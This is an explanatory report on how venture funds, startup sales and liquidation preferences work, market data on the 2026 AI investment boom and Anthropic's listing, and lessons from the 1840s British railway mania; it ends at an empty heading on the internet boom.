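# AI investment booms, startup acquisitions and the products that get built

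## How venture funds, startup sales and investment bubbles work

Venture capital is money that investors put into young companies in exchange for shares. It suits companies that may earn nothing for years and may well fail, but could become very large. Many artificial intelligence (AI) startups fit that description. Banks have little reason to lend to such companies, because a lender gets back at most the loan plus interest, while a shareholder's stake gains value as the company grows. Investors can't spend shares in a private company, so they eventually need a buyer for them. The buyer is often an incumbent, an established company that the startup might otherwise have competed with.

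This arrangement raises two questions about AI. The first is whether investors are paying more for AI companies than those companies will ever earn. The second is whether founders who expect to sell build different products from founders who expect to stay independent. These questions are separate, because investors can pay a reasonable price for a startup designed for sale or overpay for one whose founders never intend to sell.

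### How a venture fund works

A venture fund pools money from outside investors. *No Exit*, a law review article on startup sales by Broughman, Wansley and Weinstein, lists the usual investors as mutual funds, pension funds, sovereign wealth funds and university endowments. These investors stay passive, while the venture capitalists who manage the fund choose the companies, often sit on their boards, and must return the proceeds by the end of the fund's life, traditionally ten years.

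Outside investors commit a sum to the fund, and the managers call for it in instalments, mostly during an investment period of three to five years, according to Chambers' *Venture Capital 2025* (2025). The managers customarily charge an annual fee of 2% and keep 20% of the profit. These terms have barely changed. Carta's *Fund Economics Report 2025* (2025), which draws on some 2,000 private funds that use the company's administration software, still finds those figures at the median for venture funds. The fee often falls once the investment period ends. Carta's *A guide to the limited partnership agreement (LPA)* explains that the managers may then lower the rate or charge it only on money they have actually invested.

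On a $200 million fund, a 2% annual fee pays the managers $4 million a year, whether or not any of the companies succeeds. Ten years at the full rate would use up $40 million and leave $160 million for buying shares. The managers usually invest some of their own money too. Carta reports a median commitment of 1.7% for venture funds, which here would be $3.4 million, less than one year's fee. Serious wealth for a manager comes from the 20% share of the gains. Because managers receive this share but don't have to cover the investors' losses, they have a reason to favor risky companies with a small chance of an enormous result.

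Startups raise money in stages. A growing startup raises a new round every twelve to twenty-four months. Each time, it issues new shares, which reduces the founders' percentage ownership, and it often adds an investor to the board. Investors can decline to fund another round if the company has disappointed them. Founders therefore seldom have more than two years before the company needs more investment, a buyer, or enough revenue to cover its expenses.

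Fund managers cannot keep their best companies indefinitely. The law restricts the resale of private shares, so there is no open market for them. The fund's investors also want cash, which they may well put into the next fund. Broughman and colleagues describe managers as trying to maximize a company's value over five to seven years, rather than the fund's nominal ten, because they need time at the start to find companies.

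Some evidence suggests that a fund's deadline affects which companies get money. Barrot (2014) found that venture funds with more time left to run chose younger companies, and that those companies later expanded their patent holdings significantly more than companies backed by funds with less time. Patents are a rough measure of ambition. The finding also concerns only the choice of company, so we can't infer from it whether managers on a short deadline push a company they already own towards a product that will sell quickly.

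Operating companies also invest in startups, without a venture fund's ten-year deadline. *No Exit* puts their share of American venture dollars at 29% in the second half of the 2000s and 49.8% in the first four years of the 2020s. A corporate investor may care what a startup builds because it wants an early look at a technology, a new customer for its own products, or a good position from which to buy the startup later.

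### When an early sale pays

Whether an offer is good depends on who is considering it. Suppose the managers of a $200 million fund aim to triple the money, to $600 million. (For the outside investors to triple their money after the managers take 20% of the profit, the fund would need $700 million.) If the fund owns 20% of a startup, a $300 million sale brings in $60 million, a tenth of the target, while a $3 billion sale brings in all of it. Most of the other companies in the portfolio will return little, so the managers have good reason to refuse the $300 million offer and keep the fund's stake.

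A seed fund, which makes the small first investments in new companies, might have $30 million in total and own 10% of the same startup. The $300 million sale pays it $30 million, which returns the entire fund, so its managers will be tempted to sell. A founder with, say, 15% may be tempted too, because the sale means $45 million and the alternative is to leave nearly all of a personal fortune in one risky company. Broughman and Fried (2013), in *Carrots and Sticks*, a study of how venture investors get startups sold, note that founders sometimes favor an offer that is lucrative for them and only modest for the investors. At this price, the seed investor and the founder lean towards selling, while the large fund's managers lean against it.

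The annual return also depends on how long the investment takes. An investor who triples the money in two years earns 73% a year, while tripling it in eight years earns about 15% a year and multiplying it by ten in ten years earns about 26%. Managers who want an impressive annual rate should therefore prefer the two-year sale, but waiting ten years makes more money, because $10 million becomes $100 million instead of $30 million. To catch up, the investor who sold early would have to earn about 16% a year on the $30 million for the remaining eight years, which is possible but not guaranteed.

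Founders have mostly put in years of work, so an annual rate of return means little to them. A founder who is tired or has an idea for another company may welcome an early sale. Among investors, Broughman and Fried point to fund managers who are about to raise their next fund and want to show they can turn shares into cash, and to managers whose current fund is about to end. Either might accept a price that a manager with eight years left would turn down.

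Venture investors in the United States almost always buy preferred shares, which carry a liquidation preference. This gives them the right to be repaid before founders and staff are paid when someone buys the company. Investors can give up the preference by converting their shares into common shares, the kind that founders and employees hold, and in a sale they do so if it pays them more.

Suppose an investor paid $50 million for 20% of a company, with a simple preference equal to the original investment. If the company is sold, the investor receives 20% of the price or the preference, whichever is larger. The preference is $50 million, or the whole price if that is lower.

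| Sale price | Value of the preference | Value after converting | Investor takes | Left for everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 million | $40 million | $8 million | $40 million | nothing |
| $100 million | $50 million | $20 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| $250 million | $50 million | $50 million | $50 million | $200 million |
| $1 billion | $50 million | $200 million | $200 million | $800 million |

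If the company sells for between $50 million and $250 million, the investor gets $50 million regardless of the exact price. Every extra dollar in that range goes to the founders, staff and other common shareholders. An investor who doubts that the company will ever be worth much more than $250 million therefore has little reason to refuse a $100 million sale today, while the founders have good reason to hold out. At $1 billion this conflict disappears, because both sides gain from a higher price.

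A preference can even lead to a sale that destroys value. Talley and Sanga (2018) imagine a startup with a $100 offer. Everyone on the board believes that continuing would give a 50% chance of a $300 sale and a 50% chance of nothing, so continuing is worth $150 on average. The investor's preference entitles them to the whole $100 if the company sells today. If the $300 sale came through, the investor would convert and take half, so continuing is worth only $75 on average to them, less than the certain $100. The founder also expects $75 from continuing, but would get nothing from selling today. The investor's nominees hold two of the three board seats, and they prefer to sell.

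In practice, founders do resist sales. Broughman and Fried collected data on 50 Silicon Valley startups that were sold in 2003 and 2004 at an average price of $55 million. In 42 of the sales, investors kept their preferences instead of converting to common stock. In 45% of the sales, investors gave up some of their proceeds to win cooperation, through bonuses for executives or extra money for common shareholders. These concessions averaged 9% of the sale price. Threats were rare. The sample is small and comes from the years after the dot-com crash, when low-priced sales were presumably common, so it probably overstates how often founders and investors clash in a boom.

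Preferences also accumulate, because each round normally creates a new class of shares with its own terms. In *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality*, Gornall and Strebulaev (2017) found an average of eight classes in the 135 American companies they studied, all unicorns (private companies with a reported value above $1 billion). One of their examples is Wish, an online retailer that had raised money at an estimated valuation of $3.7 billion. If a buyer had paid $750 million for it, the preferred shareholders would have got their money back and the common shareholders would have got nothing. A founder who raises a lot of money in a good year can therefore no longer make money from a modest sale.

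### The ways to exit

An exit is the event that lets a startup's shareholders turn their shares into money. In an acquisition, another company buys the whole business with cash or its own shares, and everyone who is due a payment gets it at about the same time. The founders usually give up control, and the new owner may dismiss them, break up the team, or use the technology for something they never intended.

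In an initial public offering (IPO), the company sells shares on a stock exchange and keeps its own management. The founders and main investors typically have to wait six months before selling, during which the price can change a lot. Investors generally lose their liquidation preferences, because underwriters insist that they convert their preferred shares to common shares, so they tend to favor an IPO only when the common shares have become valuable. Founders prefer an IPO to a sale because investors lose those preferences and founders keep their jobs. The company can also use its listed shares to buy other companies. The proportion of exits that are IPOs has fallen steeply since the early 1990s.

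An acquihire is the purchase of a company mainly for its staff, particularly its engineers. The buyer may have no use for the product. Such a deal can reflect well on the team, but it frequently means the startup has failed. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Dynamic Views of Startup Governance and Failure* (2025) groups acquihires with other soft landings that let the people involved "fail with honor" and move their talent and capital elsewhere. Anyone who counts acquisitions as successes will therefore include some of these soft landings. In a similar arrangement, the license-and-hire deal, a large company licenses a startup's technology and hires its key people. The startup survives as a legal entity, and the license fee pays off its investors.

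Shareholders can also sell while the company stays private. In a tender offer, the company or a group of outside investors offers to buy shares from employees and early backers, and American rules keep the offer open for twenty days. In 2024, the payments company Stripe made its employees a tender offer worth $700 million. Fund managers can also set up a continuation fund, a new fund that buys the shares held by the old one. The old fund's investors either take cash or move into the new fund. Because the managers act for both the buyer and the seller, it is hard for them to set a fair price. By the mid-2010s, the average venture fund was already lasting fourteen years, partly because funds simply extended their terms. An exit is still needed after any of these sales, since whoever bought the shares will want to sell them too.

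The same company can be valued very differently depending on how its shares are sold. Adobe agreed to buy the design software company Figma for $20 billion, then dropped the deal in December 2023 under pressure from competition authorities. A tender offer in May 2024 valued Figma at $12.5 billion. Figma went public in July 2025 and ended its first day of trading with a market value of $67.7 billion. This case is extreme, and a first-day price is a poor guide to lasting value, but it shows why investors like to have several ways to sell.

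Broughman and colleagues put a value on that choice with a simple model. It assumes that the acquisition price and the IPO price are independent, and that each is equally likely to fall anywhere between V − σ and V + σ. Either route alone is worth V on average. If the owners can wait and pick the better of the two, the average rises to V + σ/3, or slightly more if staying private is a tolerable fallback. Removing acquisitions costs between σ/6 and σ/3, depending on how good that fallback is. With V at $300 million and σ at $150 million, the loss is between $25 million and $50 million. The startup bears this loss at its founding, years before anyone makes an offer. Investors would demand a larger stake for the same money, and some startups would get no money at all. So the possibility of a sale can affect which companies exist even when the sale never happens. Treating the two prices as independent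 overstates the value of choice, because a boom tends to raise both.

IPO prices swing more than acquisition prices. By the same article's measure, the yearly total value of venture-backed IPOs varied more than three times as much as that of acquisitions from 1985 to 2023. In hot markets, according to the article, speculative demand can push a newly listed company's price far above its intrinsic value, which is what people usually mean by a bubble.

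### Bubbles and hype cycles

One definition of a bubble is a price above fundamental value. Fundamental value is the cash an asset will pay its owners in future, discounted because money next year is worth less than money now. This definition is very hard to apply. Suppose a business will pay out $1 billion next year and investors discount at 10%. The standard formula divides next year's payment by the discount rate minus the growth rate. If payments grow 5% a year forever, the business is worth $20 billion. If they grow 8%, it is worth $50 billion. Two careful people can disagree by three percentage points about a new technology, so at a price between those values, one would see a bubble and the other a bargain. The value of a startup with no profits depends entirely on forecasts. Later earnings show which forecast was closer, but an investor who was disappointed may still have made a reasonable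 bet.

A startup's price is also uncertain. Newspapers report a valuation that multiplies the price of the newest shares by the total number of shares, which assumes that all shares are worth the same. In October 2014 the payments company Square sold preferred shares at $15.46 each, and with 388 million shares in all, its reported valuation was $6 billion. But the new shares came with guarantees that the older ones lacked. Gornall and Strebulaev's model, which values each class of shares separately, put Square at $2.2 billion. Thirteen months later Square went public at $9 a share. The published version of their study, *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2020), finds that the reported valuations of 135 unicorns averaged 48% above fair value. The gap comes from treating all shares as equal, so the investors who bought the protected shares did not necessarily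 overpay.

Under the other definition, a bubble is a sharp rise in prices followed by a crash, regardless of fundamental value. The economist Eugene Fama, who doubts that bubbles exist, uses a stricter definition, an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline", and argues that nobody has shown such declines to be predictable. Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018), in *Bubbles for Fama*, tested the claim on American industries from 1926 to 2014. They found 40 cases in which an industry's shares rose by at least 100% in two years, both outright and relative to the market. Of these, 21 crashed, which they defined as a fall of 40% within the following two years.

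Fama was half right. Average returns after a run-up roughly matched the market's, because many of the industries kept rising. Health stocks, for example, doubled between 1976 and 1978 and then gained more than 65% a year for three more years. But the probability of a crash grew with the size of the rise. It was 20% after an industry had beaten the market by 50 percentage points over two years, 53% after 100 points and 80% after 150. Crashes were more likely after run-ups in which volatility rose, companies issued many new shares, and the youngest companies gained the most. Among American industries, sales growth did not help distinguish the run-ups that crashed from those that lasted.

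Even correct warnings came early. In the 21 run-ups that ended badly, prices peaked an average of six months after the industry first qualified, having risen another 30%. The sample is also effectively smaller than 40 cases, because four of them come from the technology boom of the late 1990s. The test requires monthly market prices, which private startups do not have. A startup's reported value can stay unchanged for a year or more between funding rounds, so the first sign of a fall may be that the next round never takes place.

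Prices can fit one definition but not the other. They may be too high and then fall slowly while earnings catch up, which is overpricing without a crash. They may also be sensible when investors pay them, then collapse on unforeseeable bad news.

A hype cycle, unlike a bubble, is a pattern in what people expect of a technology: inflated hopes, then disappointment, then a partial recovery as users learn what it is good for. The research firm Gartner uses the same name for a chart that plots expectations, not prices, over time. Hype and bubbles often occur together because hopeful people buy shares, but either can occur without the other. Enthusiasm for a line of government-funded research can rise and collapse with no shares to trade. Investors can also be right that a technology will spread and still lose money if competition passes most of the benefit to customers. A survey in which companies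 report disappointment with their AI tools is therefore evidence about expectations, and it is relevant to share prices only to the extent that investors had expected those companies to keep paying.

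## Market data on the AI investment boom

Venture investors put $515.8 billion into American startups in the first nine months of 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and almost 83% of it went to AI companies. *AI takes 83% of US venture investment* (Didymus, 2026) takes these figures from the Venture Monitor, a quarterly report by the data company PitchBook and the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), a US trade body. In all of 2025, venture investment totaled $320 billion, with 65.4% in AI (NVCA, 2026).

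Investment outside AI barely changed, from about $111 billion in 2025 to an annual rate of $119 billion in the first nine months of 2026 (about $89 billion in total). Investment in AI companies rose from $209 billion in all of 2025 to $427 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Since 2025, AI has therefore mostly attracted extra money rather than taking it from other startups. However, the AI label is loose, and a software company that adds a chatbot may count as an AI company the next year.

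Most of this money goes to very few companies. Funding rounds of $100 million or more, called megadeals, took 87.5% of American venture dollars in the first half of 2026, according to The Next Web's *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars* (2026). The *Q1 2026 PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026) shows that five companies received $195.6 billion in the first quarter. In 2025, half of the money went to 0.05% of deals, according to the *Q4 2025 PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026). That works out to about eight deals. Fundraising by venture firms is concentrated too, with five firms raising 73.1% of new commitments in the first quarter of 2026.

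We can therefore learn little about an ordinary AI startup from the $515.8 billion total, and valuations are more informative. At Series A, usually a startup's first large round, investors value AI companies at roughly twice as much as other companies. From Series D onwards, they value them at 6.6 times as much. An ordinary founder with an AI product gets a better price than one without, but only the few companies that reach the late rounds get the largest premium.

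Investment has slowed since the spring. SiliconANGLE's *PitchBook* (2026) gives a first-half total of $412.7 billion, which leaves about $103 billion for the third quarter, half the average of the previous two quarters. AI's share fell from 86% in the first half to about 69% in the third quarter. Worldwide, AI funding fell from $239.1 billion in the first quarter to $103.3 billion in the third, according to *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous* (Minevich, 2026). Five deals made up so much of the first quarter's total that the absence of a few deals that large could explain most of that drop. The number of deals has also fallen. *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026) describes a market in which more money reaches fewer startups.

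### Capital spending and borrowing

The largest technology companies spend more on AI than all venture investors combined. Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan more than $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026), which draws on the companies' October results. Capital spending pays for long-lived assets, here mainly data centers, chips and power equipment. Amazon plans about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion and Meta up to $145 billion.

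PIMCO, a large bond investor, puts the consensus forecast for spending by the five biggest cloud companies at about $690 billion in 2026 and $870 billion in 2027. The other, lower figure for 2026 covers more companies, so the two must differ in date or definition. By either figure, these four or five companies plan to spend more in one year than venture investors gave all American startups in 2025 and the first half of 2026 combined, or nearly as much.

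Part of the money is borrowed. The same four companies and Oracle, a software and cloud company, borrowed $326 billion in 2026, triple the 2025 total. Minevich reports that the bank Morgan Stanley expects nearly $570 billion of AI-related debt worldwide in 2026, more than double the 2025 figure. Morgan Stanley earns fees from AI financing and was one of the two lead banks in Anthropic's share sale, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the risks.

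### How circular financing works

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products. One documented case involves Alphabet and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. In April 2026, Alphabet announced an investment of up to $40 billion in Anthropic, with $10 billion upfront and $30 billion dependent on milestones, according to Caproasia. Anthropic also rents computing power from Google, and by November it had committed about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

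Money moves in a loop between Alphabet and Anthropic. Alphabet buys shares in Anthropic, which pools that cash with money from customers and other investors and spends part of the total on renting Google's computers. Google records the rent as revenue, and the long contract gives it a reason to build more data centers. If investors then value Anthropic more highly because it has secured so much computing power, Alphabet's shares in Anthropic also gain value.

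Amazon, another supplier that owns part of Anthropic, raised the value of its Anthropic shares by about $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Amazon filing quoted in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Other business partners also own shares. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of the company's non-voting shares as "primarily strategic business partners".

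A cloud company's sales can exaggerate demand for AI when it invests in its own customers. Suppose it invests $10 billion in an AI lab whose customers pay the lab $5 billion, and the lab spends all $15 billion on the cloud company's computers. The cloud company reports $15 billion in sales, but only $5 billion of that came from the lab's customers. If the cloud company stops investing, its sales fall by two-thirds, even if the lab keeps all its customers.

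Alphabet's deal is less circular than that. Even if Alphabet invests the full $40 billion and Anthropic sends every dollar back, that money would cover only a third of the $121.3 billion. Customers and other investors have to supply the rest. OpenAI has depended more heavily on outside money. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, calculate that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in annual costs went to Microsoft, also an investor in OpenAI. OpenAI's revenue that year was $13.07 billion, so it paid Microsoft more than it took in from all its customers.

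A supplier can also support a customer without giving it cash. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has guaranteed up to $105 billion of lease payments on a data center campus in Ohio built for OpenAI. The guarantee costs Nvidia nothing while OpenAI pays its rent. If OpenAI stopped paying, Nvidia would owe the rent just as one of its main customers was buying less from it.

None of this is fraudulent in itself. Carmakers lend money to car buyers, and the loans are sound if the buyers have incomes. The soundness of AI financing similarly depends on how much the labs earn from customers who have no stake in them, and the best recent evidence of that comes from Anthropic's accounts.

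### The Anthropic listing

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that the company offered 980 million shares at $83 each, which comes to $81.3 billion. The previous IPO record was the roughly $75 billion that the rocket company SpaceX raised in June. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.76 trillion. Private investors had valued it at $380 billion in February.

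That closing price implies about 18 billion shares in total, so the offering covered only about 5% of the company. The company's valuation is therefore based on trading in a small fraction of its shares, and it may change when founders and early investors are allowed to sell, usually after six months. Anyone who bought at the opening price was down 13% by the end of the day.

The listing came soon after Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, on revenue of $33.2 billion. About $94 billion of the loss was an accounting adjustment on financing agreements, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Anthropic's operating loss was about $1.3 billion, with $693 million in the first half and $567 million in the third quarter. The remaining $9 billion or so of the net loss also came from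 outside operations.

The adjustment comes largely from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Reuters' *Anthropic logged net loss of over US$80 billion in first half* (2026) attributes much of the first-half loss to the notes' rising value. Suppose a company borrows $10 billion and the lender may swap the loan for shares worth $10 billion. If the share price triples, the lender's claim is worth $30 billion, and the company records a $20 billion loss without paying out any cash. The recorded loss therefore grows as the company becomes more valuable. The other shareholders bear the real cost, because the lender gets shares at the old, low price and everyone else owns a smaller part of the company.

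Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Its operations came close to breaking even but made a loss, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. The company blames the loss mainly on $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice and a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that quarter-on-quarter revenue growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million.

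The $104 billion loss is therefore poor evidence of a bubble. Anthropic's $895.4 billion in spending commitments is more worrying. Nearly all of it is for computing and infrastructure, and $70 billion is due in the next twelve months. At the third-quarter rate, annual revenue would be $68 billion, slightly less than those payments alone. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports that a draft prospectus in September had listed $518 billion of computing that Anthropic largely cannot cancel.

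### How far AI shares fell in autumn 2026

Nvidia's shares reached a record on October 6, 2026. By mid-November they had fallen more than 30%, a loss of nearly $2 trillion in market value. On the day of Anthropic's listing, Nvidia was worth $3.6 trillion, still more than almost any other company.

The fall extended beyond Nvidia. American share indexes hit seven-month lows on November 19 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), and the Nasdaq Composite, which includes many technology companies, fell 2.3% that day (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat*). Technology shares were still weaker than others in early December. Market prices published on December 4 with *Everyone Sees Anthropic's $104B Loss* (Sirois, 2026) show the Nasdaq 100, which tracks large Nasdaq companies, down 2.2% and an index of smaller American companies almost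 flat.

Nvidia's fall is a poor measure of opinion about AI because the company had troubles of its own. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on November 12, and Congress called him to testify. Some of the selling probably reflected doubts about the company's management. The drop was also smaller than the 40% that Greenwood, Shleifer and You used to define a crash, and their definition applies to whole industries, not single companies. By early December, Nvidia, the most important AI share, had fallen steeply, and the wider market had fallen less. Anthropic still raised a record sum during this period, which suggests that investors had become more cautious without abandoning AI.

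### Three tests of current prices

The simplest test is to compare a company's value with its revenue. Here is Anthropic's $1.76 trillion value at the first close, divided by four revenue figures.

| Revenue figure | Amount | Value divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Actual revenue in 2025 | $4.6 billion | 384 |
| Third quarter of 2026, times four | $67.8 billion | 26 |
| Average analyst forecast for 2027 | $129.8 billion | 14 |
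| Low end of PitchBook's requirement for 2030 | $345 billion | 5 |

The 2027 forecast that Sirois cites is the average of twenty analysts' estimates. It's less demanding than it looks, because it requires average quarterly revenue of about $32 billion, less than double Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

According to PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 and a gross margin of 40% to 50% to justify an earlier valuation of $965 billion. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service. Even the lower revenue figure would require growth of 39% a year for three years from the 2027 forecast.

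The first closing price was 1.8 times that earlier valuation. If the required revenue rises in proportion, which is a crude assumption, Anthropic would need revenue of at least $629 billion in 2030, and growth of 69% a year from 2027. Few companies of any size have grown that fast, although Anthropic has grown much faster until now. Its gross margin was 41.8% in the third quarter, near the bottom of PitchBook's range. PitchBook estimates that the company's fair value would fall by 70% to 81% if the margin dropped below 35%, so a price war could do as much damage as a shortage of customers.

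Nvidia passes this kind of test more easily. It trades at about 30 times its earnings, and its latest quarterly revenue was 103% higher than a year earlier. But most of Nvidia's revenue comes from other companies' capital spending, so its earnings will last only if that spending pays off.

A second test asks how much revenue would repay the investment. Take the $740 billion that the four companies plan to spend in 2026, and suppose their investors want a return of 10% a year. If the assets are useful for n years, the cash they must produce each year is

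annual cash = investment × 0.10 ÷ (1 − 1.10⁻ⁿ)

With a useful life of five years, that comes to about $195 billion a year. If half of revenue is left after electricity, staff and other running costs, the companies need $390 billion in additional revenue a year for five years. If the assets last ten years, they need $241 billion a year. The true figure depends on the mix of assets, because AI chips lose value quickly while buildings and power lines last for decades. Spending $870 billion in 2027 would add $459 billion a year to the revenue needed, assuming a five-year life.

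Anthropic's revenue was running at $68 billion a year in the third quarter. OpenAI's was running at about $23 billion a year in the first quarter, based on the $5.7 billion that Global Rift reports for that quarter. Together that is less than a quarter of the $390 billion. The four companies also use their data centers for search, advertising and ordinary cloud services, so AI revenue doesn't have to cover the full amount. But the labs pass on only part of their revenue to the companies that own the data centers. AI revenue still has to grow several times over to pay for one year of construction.

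A third test is whether the companies could keep building without borrowing. PIMCO estimates that capital spending will use about 94% of the big cloud companies' operating cash flow in 2026 and 2027, up from 40% in 2023. If spending matches the $690 billion forecast, that leaves about $44 billion for dividends, share buybacks and everything else. Amazon spent $42.4 billion more than its operations brought in over the past twelve months. In the third quarter, Alphabet overspent its operating cash flow by $9.1 billion and Meta by $2.1 billion, while Microsoft had $18.6 billion left over.

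These companies borrow by choice. They could cut construction next year and have plenty of cash again, though their suppliers would suffer. Smaller companies don't have that option. The yield on 2031 bonds from CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, passed 16% in October, a level that usually signals distress. Minevich cites a Reuters figure of nearly 63% for the chance that CoreWeave defaults within five years. Lenders considered CoreWeave this risky even though Nvidia has agreed to buy its unsold capacity until 2032.

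The labs fall somewhere in between. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the listing, which covers the $70 billion due within a year. OpenAI has signed about $1.4 trillion of infrastructure commitments over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year, and does not expect a profit until 2029 or 2030. HSBC estimates that OpenAI still needs to secure about $207 billion to fund its plans. OpenAI therefore depends on investors staying enthusiastic for several more years.

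### The dispute over current prices

Minevich, writing in *Fortune*, thinks the financing is the weak point. Chipmakers and cloud companies fund their customers, lenders finance data centers based on those customers' promises, and the valuations of both sides depend on the same revenue. If one large customer fails, its suppliers lose both their sales to it and their investment in it. He expects a wave of distressed and underused data centers between 2028 and 2031. He is still optimistic about AI itself, and compares the situation to the fiber-optic networks of the late 1990s, which outlived many of the companies that paid for them.

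*Global Rift* reaches a similar conclusion from the spending figures. It describes demand as real but revenue as unlikely to arrive in time. It places the test in 2027 and 2028, when depreciation, refinancing and computing contracts all fall due. It also reports that two customers provide nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, so losing either would hurt the company.

Sirois, who owns Anthropic shares and says he keeps buying more, makes the opposite case. He argues that Claude will be hard to replace because business software companies are building it into their products. Workday is pairing Claude with its personnel and finance tools, and the security company CrowdStrike is connecting its products to Claude. He also points out that operations brought in $2.64 billion of cash in the third quarter.

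The accounts support the optimists better than these partnerships do. More than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic over twelve months. The company rented expensive computing power at short notice because demand was higher than expected, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic's quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*. Microsoft also couldn't get data centers built as fast as it had planned. The largest buyers were short of capacity in 2026, whereas one would expect idle machines and falling rents in a market with too many data centers.

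PitchBook also expects the shift of venture money towards AI to last. AI coding tools make software cheaper to build, and startups can use existing models without training their own. PitchBook sells data to investors, and its partner NVCA represents them, so both benefit when venture capital is popular. This is a reason to treat their explanations with care, though it doesn't make their counts wrong.

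Two public institutions, which have no shares to sell, warned about high share prices in October 2025. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said that prices looked stretched, particularly for technology companies focused on AI, and that the risk of a sharp correction had increased. In the same week, Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), said that valuations were approaching those of the internet boom twenty-five years earlier. Because their job is to prepare for losses that may never come, both institutions described a risk without saying when prices would fall. Nvidia's shares did not reach their record until a year later, after which they fell more than 30%.

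The shortage of computing power is strong evidence that people want what the labs sell. It is weaker evidence that the prices are right, because customers may want far less once prices cover the cost of construction. Anthropic's gross margin shows that it already charges more than the direct cost of its service, but it must also pay for research and long-term commitments while competitors cut their prices. An investor can defend a value of $1.76 trillion if they expect margins to hold and revenue to grow about fivefold between 2027 and 2030, but not if they expect AI models to become cheap and interchangeable, even with nearly every company in the world using them.

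## What studies of the railway and internet booms found

Investors in AI cannot yet know whether revenue will grow fast enough to justify current prices. Investors in British railways in the 1840s and in internet companies in the late 1990s had the same problem. Both groups were right that the technology would spread, but many of them lost money.

### The British railway boom of the 1840s

British railway shares more than doubled in price between 1843 and the autumn of 1845, as Quinn and Turner show in *Democratising Speculation* (2020). By then promoters had submitted 562 new railway schemes to Parliament, whose permission they needed to force landowners to sell.

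A buyer of railway shares typically put down a small deposit, perhaps £1 on a £20 share, and owed the other £19 whenever the company called for it. Construction spending therefore peaked in 1847, two years after share prices did. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) puts that year's spending at about £44 million. British gross domestic product (GDP) was somewhere between £460 million and £600 million, so railways took 7% to 10% of the economy's output. The $740 billion that four technology companies plan to spend in 2026 is a little over 2% of American GDP.

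Railway share prices fell from mid-1845 until late 1849. The novelist Charlotte Brontë owned shares in the York and North Midland Railway, which rose from £50 to £120 and then fell to £20, 83% below their peak. Charles Darwin's main holding fell by about 55%. Investors who kept their shares for the income had hoped for dividends of 10% a year, at a time when government bonds paid about 3%. Dividends on ordinary railway shares averaged about 2.8% between 1849 and 1858, according to Odlyzko's *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania* (2012).

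Private individuals supplied nearly all the money, and Odlyzko describes most of them as new to the share market. *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (Campbell and Turner, 2012) disputes the usual view that these investors were amateurs.

Odlyzko thinks investors could have foreseen the losses with ordinary arithmetic. Railway revenue was £6 million in 1845. The planned network could pay the expected dividends only if revenue reached about £60 million by about 1850, which would have been more than a tenth of GDP. Actual revenue in 1852 was £15 million. Investors also had forecasts from traffic takers, who counted the passengers and goods already moving on roads and canals along a proposed route. This method was remarkably accurate in the 1830s but failed badly in the 1840s. Building and running the lines also cost more than planned.

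Investors had some reason to be optimistic, because railway revenue had already made a comparable tenfold jump after a smaller boom in the 1830s. In a separate study comparing railways with other companies, Campbell concludes that a bubble did not cause the rise and fall of railway shares. Investors may have priced the shares sensibly on the information they had but failed to foresee how far profits would fall. Historians therefore still disagree about whether prices rose above fundamental value even in this boom, though it was clearly a bubble in the sense of a sharp rise followed by a crash.

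The railways were useful. Parliament approved about 8,000 miles of line during the boom, and companies had built about 4,000 of them by the early 1850s. They kept building as their shares fell because they had already spent so much that finishing a line with a poor return was better than abandoning it. By the early 1920s the network had grown to about 24,000 miles, close to the length enthusiasts in 1845 had expected it to reach within six years. Revenue in 1905 was £109.4 million, well above the £60 million that had once seemed absurd. In 1845 a satirist wrote about a worthless railway through an empty Highland valley, and by 1894 two railways ran through the valley that readers thought he had in mind.

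*This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) presents the railway boom of the 1830s, by contrast, as wildly speculative but profitable. Investors put in about £70 million, and share prices collapsed at first. But the lines did good business once they opened, and people who had kept their shares earned more than they would have from government bonds. That success helped persuade the investors of the 1840s that a much larger network would be profitable too.

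### The internet and telecoms boom

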